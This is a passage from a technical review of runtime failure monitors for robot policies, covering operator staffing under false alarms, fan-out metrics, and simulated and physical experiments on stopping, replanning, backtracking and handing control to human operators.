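Suppose a robot does nothing useful while it waits for an operator or during the minute of handling, and then completes its episode. With eight operators, each alarm takes 74 seconds of robot time, so 375 alarms an hour use up 7.7 robot-hours, enough time for 232 episodes. With ten operators, the loss is 194 episodes an hour, nearly all of it from handling time.

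These figures are too high, because a stopped robot can't raise another alarm. Each robot works for 16 minutes on average between alarms. When n of the 100 robots are waiting for an operator or with one, the rest raise (100 − n) / 16 alarms a minute, so alarms arrive more slowly as the queue grows. Queueing theorists call this the machine-repair model, named for mechanics who look after a fixed number of machines. The table compares it with Erlang C.

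| Operators | Mean wait, Erlang C | Episodes lost per hour, Erlang C | Mean wait, fleet of 100 | Episodes lost per hour, fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 s | 363 | 19 s | 228 |
| 8 | 14 s | 232 | 7 s | 195 |
| 9 | 5 s | 204 | 3 s | 184 |
| 10 | 2 s | 194 | 1 s | 179 |

The correction matters most when staff are scarce. It also weakens the case for a generous staffing margin, because with the correction, going from eight operators to ten recovers 16 episodes an hour rather than 38. Adding operators cannot bring the loss below about 176 episodes an hour, because handling alone accounts for that much.

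The operators also save episodes. If the robots ignored every alarm, they would complete 2,700 tasks an hour. With eight operators they start about 2,805 episodes an hour, and if the operators rescue every detected failure, 98% of the episodes succeed. The robots then complete about 2,750 tasks an hour, a gain of 50 for eight people's work. With unlimited operators the gain would be 67, and without false alarms it would be 127, so false alarms remove nearly half of the possible gain. These totals leave out resets and damage after failures, and including them would strengthen the case for calling a human.

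### A better policy with the same false-alarm rate

If a new policy fails in only 1% of episodes, while d and f stay the same, the monitor raises 24 true alarms and about 149 false ones an hour. Failures have fallen by 90%, but the offered load has only fallen from 6.25 to about 2.9 operators, and 86% of alarms are now false. Even a policy that never failed would trigger 150 false alarms an hour, an offered load of 2.5 operators.

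Five operators would keep the average wait to about 6 seconds under Erlang C. Each would handle about 30 false alarms and five real ones an hour.

At this failure rate, calling for help also lowers output. Without the monitor, the fleet would complete 2,970 tasks an hour. With unlimited operators and perfect rescues, it would complete about 2,910, because the robot time spent on false alarms loses more tasks than the rescues gain. With these inputs, calling for help breaks even at a failure rate of about 5.3%, so here too a policy that fails less often needs a monitor with fewer false alarms.

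### Fan-out

Robotics researchers often express operator workload as fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define interaction time as the expected time a person needs to bring the robot back to peak performance. Fan-out is then

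neglect time / interaction time + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one works, and the 1 is the first robot. In the example, 16 minutes of work and one minute of handling give a fan-out of 17. Crandall and colleagues extend the idea to mixed teams, where each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to handle all the others.

Fan-out is an upper limit, and the definition works best when robots need attention one after another, whereas random alarms can overlap. In the machine-repair model, one operator with 17 of these robots would be busy 86% of the time, and each alarm would wait nearly three minutes on average. Pooling the eight operators, so that any of them can take any call, gives an average wait of 7 seconds, compared with about 80 seconds if each had their own group of 12 or 13 robots.

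Calculating fan-out also requires a false-alarm rate. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the underlying model assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms. In the example, the robots would work for 25 minutes between true alarms, which gives a fan-out of 26 if only true alarms are counted. Including false alarms reduces it to 17.

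Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. They also note that neglect time depends partly on trust, since people who distrust a robot step in sooner. A fan-out measured with one robot and a fresh operator is therefore likely to be too high for a large fleet.

### Fewer calls from the same alarms

Robots can reduce the load by attempting an automatic recovery before calling an operator. Suppose a ten-second routine resolves half of the true alarms and 80% of the false ones. The operators then receive 120 true and 27 false requests an hour, and the load falls from 6.25 to 2.45. Each hour, the recovery attempts take about one robot-hour but avoid 3.8 robot-hours of handling, which gives the fleet time for about 83 more episodes.

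The remaining requests will probably be harder, because the routine has removed the easy ones. If they take two minutes each, the load is 4.9, so it falls much less than the number of calls does. A routine can also wrongly mark a problem as fixed, which turns a detected failure into a missed one.

A robot can also withdraw a request while it waits, for example because a person who was blocking the arm has moved away. If the trouble clears by itself after an average of 30 seconds, the average wait in the Erlang C model with eight operators falls from 14 seconds to about 2, although the robots withdraw only 8% of their requests. Withdrawals have this large effect because they happen when the queue is long. But the robot has to check that the trouble has gone, since a failure score may fall simply because the arm has stopped moving.

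### When alarms arrive together

All of these calculations assume that robots raise alarms independently of one another. But robots in a fleet often share a policy, a monitor, a network and a building, so a bad software update or a change in the light can affect them all. Vehicles can all be affected by a blackout that turns off traffic signals, as in San Francisco in December 2025. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers another shared cause, an emergency order that restricts automated driving across an area. Passengers who can't drive might then all need a remote driver at about the same time.

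Conformal calibration limits the probability of a false alarm in one new episode, but not how many false alarms happen together. Suppose low sun confuses every robot's camera for two consecutive minutes in every 40, and the monitor raises a false alarm in every good episode during those two minutes and in none at other times. Its false-alarm rate is 2/40, or 5%. The monthly total would look the same as if the alarms were independent.

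During the bad stretch, though, about 98 of the 100 robots stop, 90 with false alarms and eight with true ones. If they all call at once, eight operators take about 12 minutes to clear the queue, and the average wait is about five minutes. Adding two operators, which cuts the everyday wait from 14 seconds to 2, only shortens this one to about four minutes. The eight robots that are really failing wait in the same queue as the 90 that aren't, unless the operators can tell them apart.

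A less extreme shared cause might double the alarm rate. Requests would then arrive at 12.5 a minute, while eight operators can finish only eight a minute. Under Erlang C's assumptions, the backlog would grow by 4.5 requests a minute without limit, reaching 45 after ten minutes. In a fleet of 100, it grows more slowly because fewer robots are left to raise alarms. About 20 robots are waiting after ten minutes, and the queue levels off near 28. At that point each robot waits about three and a half minutes for an operator, and only 64 robots are working at any moment, so the fleet runs about 1,920 episodes an hour instead of 2,805. Once the alarm rate returns to normal, the operators need about another nine minutes to clear the queue.

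Large pools of operators absorb independent requests efficiently, so they have little spare capacity. In Goodall's five-minute case, the national pool is only about 6% larger than its average load in the busiest hours. He tested it with a sudden evacuation that put a million extra cars on the road at the night shift's peak, about 6% more than usual. The share of requests that had to wait rose from less than one in 10,000 to 57%, though the average wait was still only 8 seconds. Each car in this scenario needs help at its usual rate. If the disaster also doubled that rate, the load would be nearly double what the pool could handle.

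### Staffing for batches

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, work out staffing for requests that arrive in batches. Their main case is a proposed service in which a single vehicle that expects trouble creates a batch by sending out many simulated versions of the next few moments, which a crowd of operators answers simultaneously. The mathematics also applies to batches with other origins, and they mention groups of vehicles travelling close together and rapid bursts of requests.

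Their model finds the number of operators needed to keep the probability that no operator is free below a target, which they set at one in 1,000. Doubling the number of batches per hour less than doubles the staff needed, because busy and quiet moments partly cancel out, but doubling the size of each batch exactly doubles the staff needed if the batches are large.

Daw and colleagues estimated how many operators the ten US metropolitan areas with the most driving would need if every vehicle were automated, disengagements happened at Waymo's 2018 rate and each task took a minute on average. At peak hour, Los Angeles would need 21.5 operators per unit of batch size and Minneapolis 11.7, or 2,150 and 1,170 operators if each batch contained 100 tasks. Los Angeles has 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis but would need only 1.8 times as many operators.

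Daw and colleagues also modelled a taxi fleet, using New York mileage and the 2018 disengagement rate of GM's Cruise unit in San Francisco. With 500 tasks per batch, the service needs no more operators than taxis once the fleet reaches 1,000. They take this as evidence that remote support is more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. If the evening shift lasts 12 hours, a thousand taxis driving at the assumed rate would have about two disengagements an hour. The resulting tasks would keep only about 16 operators busy on average, but because they arrive in bursts, the centre might need close to 1,000 operators on hand when a batch arrives.

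A rougher formula, based on the bell curve, shows how batching affects staffing for the 100 robots. If requests arrive in batches of n, the number of busy operators varies around the offered load a with a standard deviation of √(a(n + 1) / 2). If alarms arrive singly, the standard deviation is 2.5, and covering the average plus two standard deviations takes about 11 operators. If the same 375 alarms arrive in groups of ten, the standard deviation rises to 5.9 and about 18 operators are needed. A manager who knows only the hourly total can't tell these cases apart. Daw and colleagues warn that the formula is unreliable when requests are rare, and that treating batches as merely a higher arrival rate always leaves the centre short of staff.

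### Operators who drive the whole trip

Requests can also bunch up because of the daily work schedule. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulated trucks in the Dutch province of South Holland that operators steer remotely for entire trips, with no driver on board. An operator can serve more than one truck only because trucks spend part of the day loading and unloading. The model doesn't include failure alarms, so its staffing ratios don't carry over to robots that call for help occasionally, but it does show the effect of handoffs that each last an hour or more.

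The delivery schedules come from a freight model fitted to Dutch truck records, with 1% of the tours assigned to remote driving. When a truck is ready to leave, it joins a queue, and the next free operator takes it after a takeover period of zero to three minutes. Operators either rest for 45 minutes after at most 4.5 hours of driving or take ten-minute breaks between trips. Companies keep their existing schedules, and the model leaves out everything a driver does besides driving.

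With six operators for every ten trucks and a nine-hour shift, there was almost no delay. With five, the average wait was 4 to 10 minutes and the work took 5 to 10% longer. With three operators per ten trucks, a 5 a.m. start and three-minute takeovers, trucks that had to queue waited 85 minutes on average and the work took 86% longer. Even then, the operators were busy only 72% of the time, so that figure alone could wrongly suggest spare capacity.

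Spreading the work over 24 hours made three operators per ten trucks feasible, with average waits of 4 to 12 minutes. For the nine-hour shift, Madadi and colleagues calculate that five operators per ten trucks would save 47% of labour costs, more than the 40% saved with six, despite the longer day. That comparison counts only wages and leaves out the costs of idle trucks, late deliveries and blocked loading docks, which rise when trucks have to wait.

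## Simulation experiments: whether acting on alarms improves results

In simulation, acting on an alarm has raised success rates when the response was a quick correction that let the attempt continue. When the response was to stop and reset, ignoring the alarm was usually better. The findings may differ because the experiments use different responses, measure different things and start from policies that fail at very different rates.

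Simulators suit this question because they can run the same moment more than once. They can save the position of every joint and object, and the state of the policy, then restore them later. Researchers can let the robot continue in one copy, intervene in another, and compare the results.

The comparison gives a rescue rate (r in the earlier condition for recovery attempts), which is the share of would-be failures turned into successes, and a harm rate (q), which is the share of would-be successes turned into failures. A study that reports only the change in the overall success rate gives just the net effect of rescues and harms.

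### Which failures the robot can still recover from

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran 1,562 simulated episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, of which 262 failed. They saved the state every eight or ten time steps and restarted from 10,083 of the saved states, for a total of 128,340 replays. In each replay, the robot either carried on immediately or first ran the freeze-and-retract script described earlier. Small random errors in the arm's movements made the replays differ. Each replay kept the original deadline, so an attempt with a 220-step limit that was restored at step 100 had 120 steps left.

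A saved moment counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate from that moment was at least 50%. Three successes in four replays were enough. The researchers replayed borderline moments 16 times, and ten successes were enough for those. An episode's recoverability horizon is its last recoverable moment.

Replays are informative only if they reproduce the original episode. In 3,000 checks, the arm followed its original path exactly. A stricter test showed that the policy had received different simulated camera noise in some replays, so the researchers fixed the error and reran the affected episodes.

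| Workload | Failures | Recoverable by carrying on | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, disturbed scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, disturbed scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate arm errors | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, large arm errors | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures had a recoverable moment if the robot could use either response. The other 32 had none, so even a perfectly timed alarm could not have reliably rescued them with these two responses.

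The 14 failures recoverable by carrying on depended on the random errors. Without those errors, carrying on failed in all 61 cases that the researchers could check, while the script still produced recoverable moments in 31 of them. Unlike a plain retry, the script gives the policy a different view, so the policy is less likely to repeat its mistake.

The script did worse in the last two rows, where the researchers degraded the policy by adding larger errors to its movements. Those failures were probably due to bad luck more often than to repeated mistakes, so carrying on worked well. The script used up time or made the arm release something it was holding properly.

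Timing limits what an alarm can achieve. In the first workload, the median horizon was step 44 for carrying on and step 64 with the script, but the lack-of-progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average. The horizon can also pass before anything looks wrong. In episodes where the arm later dropped an object, the horizon for carrying on came a median of 34 steps before the drop. An alarm at a random time would also have missed the horizon in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, so a late alarm doesn't prove that the monitor is poor.

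The horizon also depends on the deadline. In a side test with π0.5, giving each replay a fresh time allowance changed the verdict on 29 of the 55 failures.

### What stopping and resetting cost

Under the earlier break-even formula, even an ideal detector would need a false-alarm rate of no more than 2.8 to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4% with π0.5. One real monitor for π0.5, which compares several plans sampled at the same moment, had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. Stopping on its alarms was still slightly worse than ignoring them, by an estimated 0.02 resets per completed task.

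A monitor modelled on *SAFE* did much worse. The researchers set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate averaged 26.5% over three runs on tasks held out from its training. With OpenVLA-OFT on disturbed scenes, acting on the monitor's alarms added 0.50 resets per completed task. At the assumed prices, half a reset costs the same as five normal attempts.

Standard detection metrics did not reveal this. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five of them to 15 combinations of monitor and workload. Three measured how well the monitor ranks failing episodes above successful ones, one combined accuracy with speed, and one checked whether alarms came before the recoverability horizon. The monitors passed 61 of the 75 tests, and the two *SAFE*-style monitors passed all 30 of theirs. But acting on the alarms did not cost less than ignoring them in any of the 15 combinations.

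The detection scores are high mainly because every failure in the experiment ran to the 220-step limit, so a monitor that only counts elapsed steps separates failed from successful episodes perfectly. In pairs of one failed and one successful episode, the lack-of-progress monitor ranked the failed one higher about 98% of the time when it used whole episodes, but only 64% of the time when it used just an early part of each.

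A plain timer also did better than the real monitors on cost. Stopping every OpenVLA-OFT attempt still running at step 168 had about the same cost as never stopping, and on one of the four workloads a timer passed the cost test that every real monitor failed. The test can be passed, since a fake monitor given the true outcomes passed it on all four workloads. However, the 61 and 0 are counts from overlapping data, so they don't measure how likely a new monitor is to fail.

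Responding to the same alarms with the less costly recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of between 3 and 13. On the two main workloads, however, the cost was still not clearly lower than that of ignoring the alarms. The researchers also tried choosing each threshold to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. In five of eight cases, the chosen threshold was so high that no alarm sounded in the test episodes. Only one of the eight appeared to reduce cost, and the reduction of 0.006 resets per task was too small to distinguish from zero.

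Acting on alarms improved results more often when the policy failed more often. The two degraded versions of OpenVLA-OFT failed in 34% and 58% of episodes, and there acting on a *SAFE*-style monitor's alarms improved results in three of six evaluations. On the 58% workload, the lack-of-progress monitor raised false alarms in 9.7% of good episodes, about the most an ideal detector could raise there without a net loss. But acting on its alarms caused a net loss of 0.26 resets per task, because it missed some failures and caught others late.

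These results apply only to robots with similar costs and failures. As in the break-even example, the prices of time and resets are assumptions, and every failure was a timeout that did no damage. The researchers also assumed the size of the random errors. They tested only one recovery script, and the disturbed scenes are variants of only ten basic tasks.

### Revising the plan while the robot moves

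In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a much gentler response. Their simulated robot drives around a kitchen, and its policy chooses 50 actions at a time, enough for five seconds of movement. Normally, the policy uses no new camera images until the robot has finished all 50. If a bowl slips out of the gripper after one second, the arm keeps moving for the next four as if it still held the bowl.

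CheckVLA adds a model that predicts what the cameras should show if the planned actions are working. When the real images differ from the prediction for long enough, an alarm makes the policy replan its remaining actions from new images. The robot keeps moving during the 0.3 seconds this takes.

The researchers disturbed 1,080 episodes by pushing an object or the robot's base, shifting a joint, or moving an object to another place. The robot succeeded in 28.6% of episodes when it completed each plan without looking again, and in 47.6% with CheckVLA, which took 1.18 times as long to run.

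Liu and colleagues measured rescue and harm by returning each episode to the moment of its first alarm and allowing a single rewrite. It rescued 16.9% of would-be failures and spoiled 2.8% of would-be successes. The alarm sounded in all 1,080 episodes, including those that would have succeeded anyway. Unnecessary rewrites were nearly always harmless, whereas an unnecessary reset always ends a good attempt.

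A single rewrite accounts for roughly 11 of the 19 points gained. The full system can rewrite again after later alarms, and it keeps a record of finished steps so that a new plan doesn't undo them.

The 19 points also overstate the value of the alarm, because the baseline policy uses new camera images so rarely. RTC and REMAC, two methods that refresh the plan on a schedule rather than after an alarm, reached 40.8% and 42.6% on the same disturbed episodes. They took 1.17 and 1.21 times as long to run as the baseline. CheckVLA's advantage over these methods is therefore about five to seven points, and its memory of finished steps may account for part of that.

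The researchers also ran 606 kitchen set-ups without adding disturbances. The success rate was 61.4% for the baseline, 64.8% with replanning at regular intervals and 68.9% with CheckVLA. Regular replanning rescued 12.3% of would-be failures and spoiled 4.6% of would-be successes, while CheckVLA rescued 21.6% and spoiled 2.7%. At those rates, CheckVLA would improve any policy that fails more than about 11% of the time, while regular replanning would help only policies that fail more than 27% of the time. Both thresholds assume that these rates stay the same for a better policy, which nobody has shown.

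A slow response can cancel the benefit. With no delay between the alarm and the new plan, 55.8% of disturbed episodes succeeded. With a one-second delay, only 31.4% did, less than the 34.0% for a robot that ignored the alarm and waited for its next scheduled look. In an audit of 140 failures that remained with the full system, about 31% were attributed to late or missed alarms and another 12% to the interventions themselves, either because a rewrite made matters worse or because the attempt had been going well.

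Liu and colleagues' result on the standard benchmark is harder to accept. They report that rewriting the plan when an alarm sounds beats regular replanning by 3.9 points, and beats the same policy without either by 8.4. But the full system rewrote its plan in only 4.8% of the 1,500 benchmark episodes, so rewrites could have rescued at most 4.8% of them, too few to explain the 8.4-point gain. The replayed comparisons don't rely on these figures and are better evidence.

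### Backing up and trying again

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tested a response that undoes some of the robot's movement. A monitor similar to the *SAFE* detector estimates the probability that the episode will fail. When the estimate crosses a threshold, a controller moves the arm back along its recent path, reopening the gripper if it passes the point where it grasped an object. The unchanged policy then tries again from there. The arm may bump into objects and move them on the way back.

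The researchers ran three VLAs on ten long simulated tasks, with 2,500 episodes per policy in each condition.

| Policy | Success without retreats | Success with retreats | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

Policies with and without retreats had the same limit of 1,040 steps, including any steps spent retreating. This was twice the usual limit, and the extra time alone raised success by 2.3 to 3.7 points. The gains in the table are in addition to that increase. The researchers chose the settings using three of their five sets of random starts. On the other two sets, the gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST held up, but the gain for π0.5 fell from 1.6 points to 0.7.

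The reductions in failures are net figures, so they don't show how many failures the retreats prevented and how many they caused. For SmolVLA, a 19% reduction could mean that retreats prevented 19% of would-be failures and caused none, or that they prevented 27% and turned 5% of would-be successes into failures.

Retreats certainly interrupted many attempts that would have succeeded. With π0-FAST, the controller fired in 33.7% of episodes, although only 14.7% fail without it. Even if it caught every failure, it must also have fired in at least 22% of the episodes that would have succeeded. Stop-and-reset would do badly with that false-alarm rate, but with retreats the success rate rose by seven percentage points. Most of the interrupted attempts evidently had time to recover.

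The result depended on the settings. With π0.5 and a threshold of 90%, retreats of a fixed 50 steps raised success by 0.8 points, but retreats of up to 150 steps lowered it by 1.9 points. Landeg and Tambe suggest that frequent long retreats use up too much of the episode, though their experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

Gains were also smaller on three sets of shorter tasks, where there were fewer failures to rescue. Three of the nine combinations of policy and task set showed slight losses. On the easiest task set, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so causing 1% of its successful attempts to fail would lose more successes than rescuing every failed attempt would gain.

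The researchers also tested how much the retreat itself reduces the gain. On another benchmark, they used the simulator to return the arm instantly to its earlier state, which no physical robot can do. Success rose by 5.7 points, compared with 2.8 when the arm had to travel back. The instant return saves travel time, positions the arm more precisely and avoids collisions, and the test doesn't separate these effects.

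### Choosing a correction, or declining to intervene

Retracing the arm's path is the same response to every failure, but a monitor that also identified the type of failure could trigger a more specific one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* describes a monitor that sorts predicted failures into ten types, such as a bad grasp or a bad placement. In one simulated example, the robot is about to put a bowl in the wrong side of a dish drainer. The alarm pauses the policy, a rule written for that type of failure shifts the gripper left, and the policy then places the bowl correctly.

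Without the shift, the same task fails. But the researchers showed this only in individual cases and didn't evaluate the corrections systematically, so there is no rescue rate, harm rate or added time to compare with the other studies.

They did evaluate the alarms. Their calibration limits false alarms and sets a minimum share of failures that the monitor must catch before the mistake happens. On familiar tasks, both requirements were met in every run where the method accepted them. In 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the requirements, the method rejected them as unachievable for the monitor.

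Together with the failure rate, the two limits guarantee a minimum share of true alarms, which ranged from 58 to 71%. In the earlier OpenVLA-OFT example, stop-and-reset needed about 93% of alarms to be true. Alarms with only this guarantee would therefore suit a less disruptive nudge better than a reset.

A robot can also decide in advance when not to intervene. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a language model to reword a VLA's instructions during a task, for example by naming the next object to move. Rewording often helps, but in some scenes the VLA does worse than it would with the original instruction. A second network predicts from the first camera image whether rewording will help. If its score is too low, the robot keeps the original wording for the whole episode. This is the same choice between intervening and leaving the policy alone that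 a failure alarm presents, but it is made before the robot moves rather than in response to an alarm.

The researchers calibrated this refusal on scenes where rewording had lowered the success rate, and set the threshold so that the system would intervene in at most about 10% of such cases. The threshold therefore limits how often the system intervenes where doing so causes harm, whereas most alarm thresholds limit how often the monitor interrupts a good episode, whether or not the interruption causes harm.

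In 10,000 simulated episodes, the success rate was 70.9% when the system always reworded the instructions, 75.0% when it refused to reword them if the predicted benefit was negative, and 76.0% with the calibrated threshold. Calibration raised the refusal rate from 43.4% to 57.7%. Where rewording would do harm, the system did it in 9.3% of cases, down from 38.9%. Where rewording would help, the rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.8%.

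The drop in harmful interventions amounts to about 13% of all episodes, yet success rose by only one point. An intervention counts as harmful if rewording lowers the average success rate in a scene, and the reduction is often modest. Jeong and colleagues note that the guarantee applies only to changes like those in the calibration scenes.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Response | Would-be failures rescued | Would-be successes spoiled | Added time | Compared with |
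|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | Stop and reset | None; a new attempt follows | 7.25%, one for each false alarm | Net loss of 0.08 resets per task | Ignoring alarms |
| Liu and colleagues, disturbed episodes | Rewrite the plan | 16.9% | 2.8% | 1.18 times the running time | Carrying on from the same moment |
| Landeg and Tambe, long tasks | Retrace and retry | Failures fall by 19–48%, net | Included in the net figure | Retreats count towards the step limit | Same policy and step limit |
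| *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* | Nudge chosen by failure type | Single demonstrations | Not evaluated | Not evaluated | Same task without the nudge |
| Jeong and colleagues | Reword instructions or refuse | Success rises from 70.9% to 76.0%, net | Included in the net figure | Outside the comparison | Always rewording |

The experiments differ most in what happens to a good attempt after a false alarm. A reset discards the attempt, while a rewritten plan or a short retreat usually lets it finish. This is why a false-alarm rate of 7% was too high in one experiment and at least 22% was tolerable in another.

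The time left after the alarm matters nearly as much. When the lack-of-progress monitor raised an alarm at step 133, the robot had 87 steps left, and the recovery script used 20 or 30 of them. That left fewer than the 97 steps a typical successful attempt took from the start. In the long tasks with retreats, an average of 810 to 870 of the 1,040 steps remained when the first retreat began, so the policy had time for another full attempt.

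The studies also use different measures of success. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure the time and number of resets needed to complete a task, while the others mainly count how many attempts succeed within a limit. A response could raise the success rate but still take more time overall if it made every attempt much slower.

Retreating probably passes the stricter test, at least for π0-FAST. This estimate uses the times assumed in the stop-and-reset study, a calculation Landeg and Tambe do not make. Failures per completed task fall from 0.172 (14.7 / 85.3) without retreats to 0.082 with them. If each failure needs a reset, retreats save 0.09 resets per completed task, or about the time of 0.9 normal attempts. The controller triggers a retreat about 0.36 times per completed task, counting only the first retreat in each episode. Retreats would therefore have to add the time of about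 two and a half normal attempts to each episode in which they occur to cancel the saving.

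## Trials on physical robots: stopping, recovering and calling an operator

In small trials on physical robot arms, holding still until an obstruction is gone and calling an operator have both worked well as responses to an alarm. The evidence on stopping is weaker because the stop described below ran on a simulated arm. All of these trials measure success more thoroughly than the downsides of false alarms. Several also use the operator's corrections to retrain the policy, so a handoff can prevent later failures as well as rescue the current episode.

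### Stopping when a safety guarantee fails

A barrier certificate is a mathematical argument that a robot will stay out of danger. It uses a function B that assigns a number to every state of the robot and its surroundings. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a robot that starts where B = 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

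Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, trained neural networks to act as B. Training can't guarantee that B never rises on average, especially once the robot or its surroundings have changed, so a monitor checks this during every episode. The monitor works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets part of it at each step that B will rise. Each step multiplies the stake by 1 + λ × (change in B), where λ is the size of the bet and depends only on earlier steps. If B doesn't rise on average, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 10%, the alarm sounds when the stake has grown tenfold. The guarantee is "anytime-valid", meaning that it holds whenever in the episode the alarm sounds. Unlike conformal calibration, the method doesn't need a set of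 successful episodes to determine the threshold.

An alarm counts as false here if B still meets its conditions, regardless of how the episode would have ended, so an alarm can be right about B and still interrupt a harmless run. In one numerical test without a robot, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, although none became unsafe.

The robot test used the π0.5 policy in LIBERO, a simulator of tabletop tasks. The arm opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack, starting each task from ten different positions. The researchers added six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 180° or pushing the hand with a constant force, for a total of 180 faulty runs. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When the alarm sounded, the robot set its motion command to zero and locked its joints.

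With the stop, the arm left the workspace in 19 of the 180 faulty runs, down from 83 without it. The monitor raised an alarm in 137 runs, so 64 of those alarms prevented an exit and 73 did not. Stopping could prevent few task completions, because only 12 of the 180 runs completed the task without the stop. All 12 were among the 30 runs with the weakest push, in which the arm never left the workspace. The monitor stopped 15 of those 30 runs, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10.

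Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stopping may disrupt runs that would otherwise have been normal, and that a monitor could in principle stop every run. None of their 30 test runs without faults triggered an alarm, but at 95% confidence the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. Their theoretical limit on that rate is looser. They lowered the alarm threshold early in each episode to catch fast failures, which by their formula raises the limit from 10% to about 27%. A constant threshold keeps the 10% limit, but with it the arm left the workspace in 40 faulty runs instead of 19.

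Some failures were too quick for the monitor to catch, even with the lower threshold. Under the strongest push, and with some of the rotated commands, the arm left the workspace in less than two seconds, before the monitor had collected enough evidence. The networks read the exact positions and speeds of the joints and objects from the simulator. A physical robot would have to estimate the objects' positions from its cameras.

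### Waiting for an obstruction to clear

A robot working at a shared table sees many changes that don't affect its task. In *PATCH*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor designed to ignore these changes. They tested it on two physical AgileX Piper arms, one folding a towel and the other putting a cup on a rack.

PATCH calculates the gripper's path from the policy's planned actions and marks it as a corridor in the overhead camera image. A neural network predicts how each small patch of the image should change if the task goes normally. The monitor ignores changes outside the corridor and changes that the robot's own movement explains. It raises an alarm only if an unexplained change inside the corridor persists.

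The researchers first compared monitors on 400 short excerpts from recorded runs, 100 for each of four situations. Any alarm in the first three situations was false.

| Monitor | No change | Clutter outside the path | Hand or towel briefly in the way | Lasting obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% |
| Failure predictor | 3% | 26% | 39% | 86% |
| Clustering of camera images | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% |
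| Any local change in the image | 9% | 12% | 97% | 98% |

The failure predictor follows the design in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. The clustering method compares each camera image with groups of familiar ones, so it flags harmless clutter that makes the scene look new. PATCH did much better on harmless changes, though it had slightly more false alarms than two of the other monitors when nothing changed. The percentages are per excerpt, so the rates for whole episodes would probably be higher.

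When an alarm went off in live runs, the arm first held still and kept its grip. If it had a skill that could fix the problem without disturbing the task, it used it. Otherwise the other arm helped if it could reach, and the system called a human only if neither arm could deal with the problem. In the demonstrations, the second arm removed an obstacle from the towel's path and stood a fallen rack upright. The first arm then resumed its original policy.

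Zhou and colleagues ran 20 disturbed trials with each of three monitors, all connected to the same set of responses. PATCH signalled correctly in 18 trials, resumed correctly in 18 and completed the task in 17. The failure predictor signalled correctly in 16 trials but resumed correctly in only seven and completed the task in six. A vision-language model, which took nearly three seconds to answer, signalled correctly in 17 trials, resumed correctly in four and completed the task in three.

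The monitors were about equally good at noticing an obstruction. The large difference in completed tasks arose mostly because some were better at recognising when the obstruction had gone. A monitor for this kind of recovery therefore needs to end alarms reliably, which the usual detection and false-alarm rates don't measure.

All of the live trials in this comparison included a disturbance, so they can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate in normal operation. None of them tested robots that ignored their alarms. The policies had succeeded in more than 90% of undisturbed runs, so most false alarms would have interrupted attempts that were going to succeed. A false alarm that only makes one arm wait delays it by a few seconds. It is more disruptive if the second arm has to leave its own task to help.

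### Why operators' corrections are useful for training

A policy trained only on human demonstrations can drift into situations that the demonstrators never encountered. A small error puts the gripper off course, the policy has no good example to follow, and the next error is larger. A standard remedy, dataset aggregation (DAgger), collects human actions in the situations that the policy reaches and adds them to the training data. Handing control to an operator produces this kind of data as a by-product.

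Hoque, Chen and colleagues, in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended the idea to fleets under the name Interactive Fleet Learning. Several robots share one policy, and a smaller number of people either operate a robot remotely or reset one that is stuck. Every robot benefits when the shared policy learns from one robot's correction. The researchers measure the result as a return on human effort. For N robots and M people, it is

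(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

where each completed task earns a reward of 1. An intervention lowers the return by taking human time, but it can raise the return later if the policy improves. The measure therefore includes the training value of handoffs, although it doesn't separate needed ones from needless ones.

Their best method assigns people first to stuck robots, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, and then to robots at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, it leaves stuck robots idle so people can teach the policy. In simulations with 100 robots and ten trained programs standing in for human supervisors, this method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the other methods.

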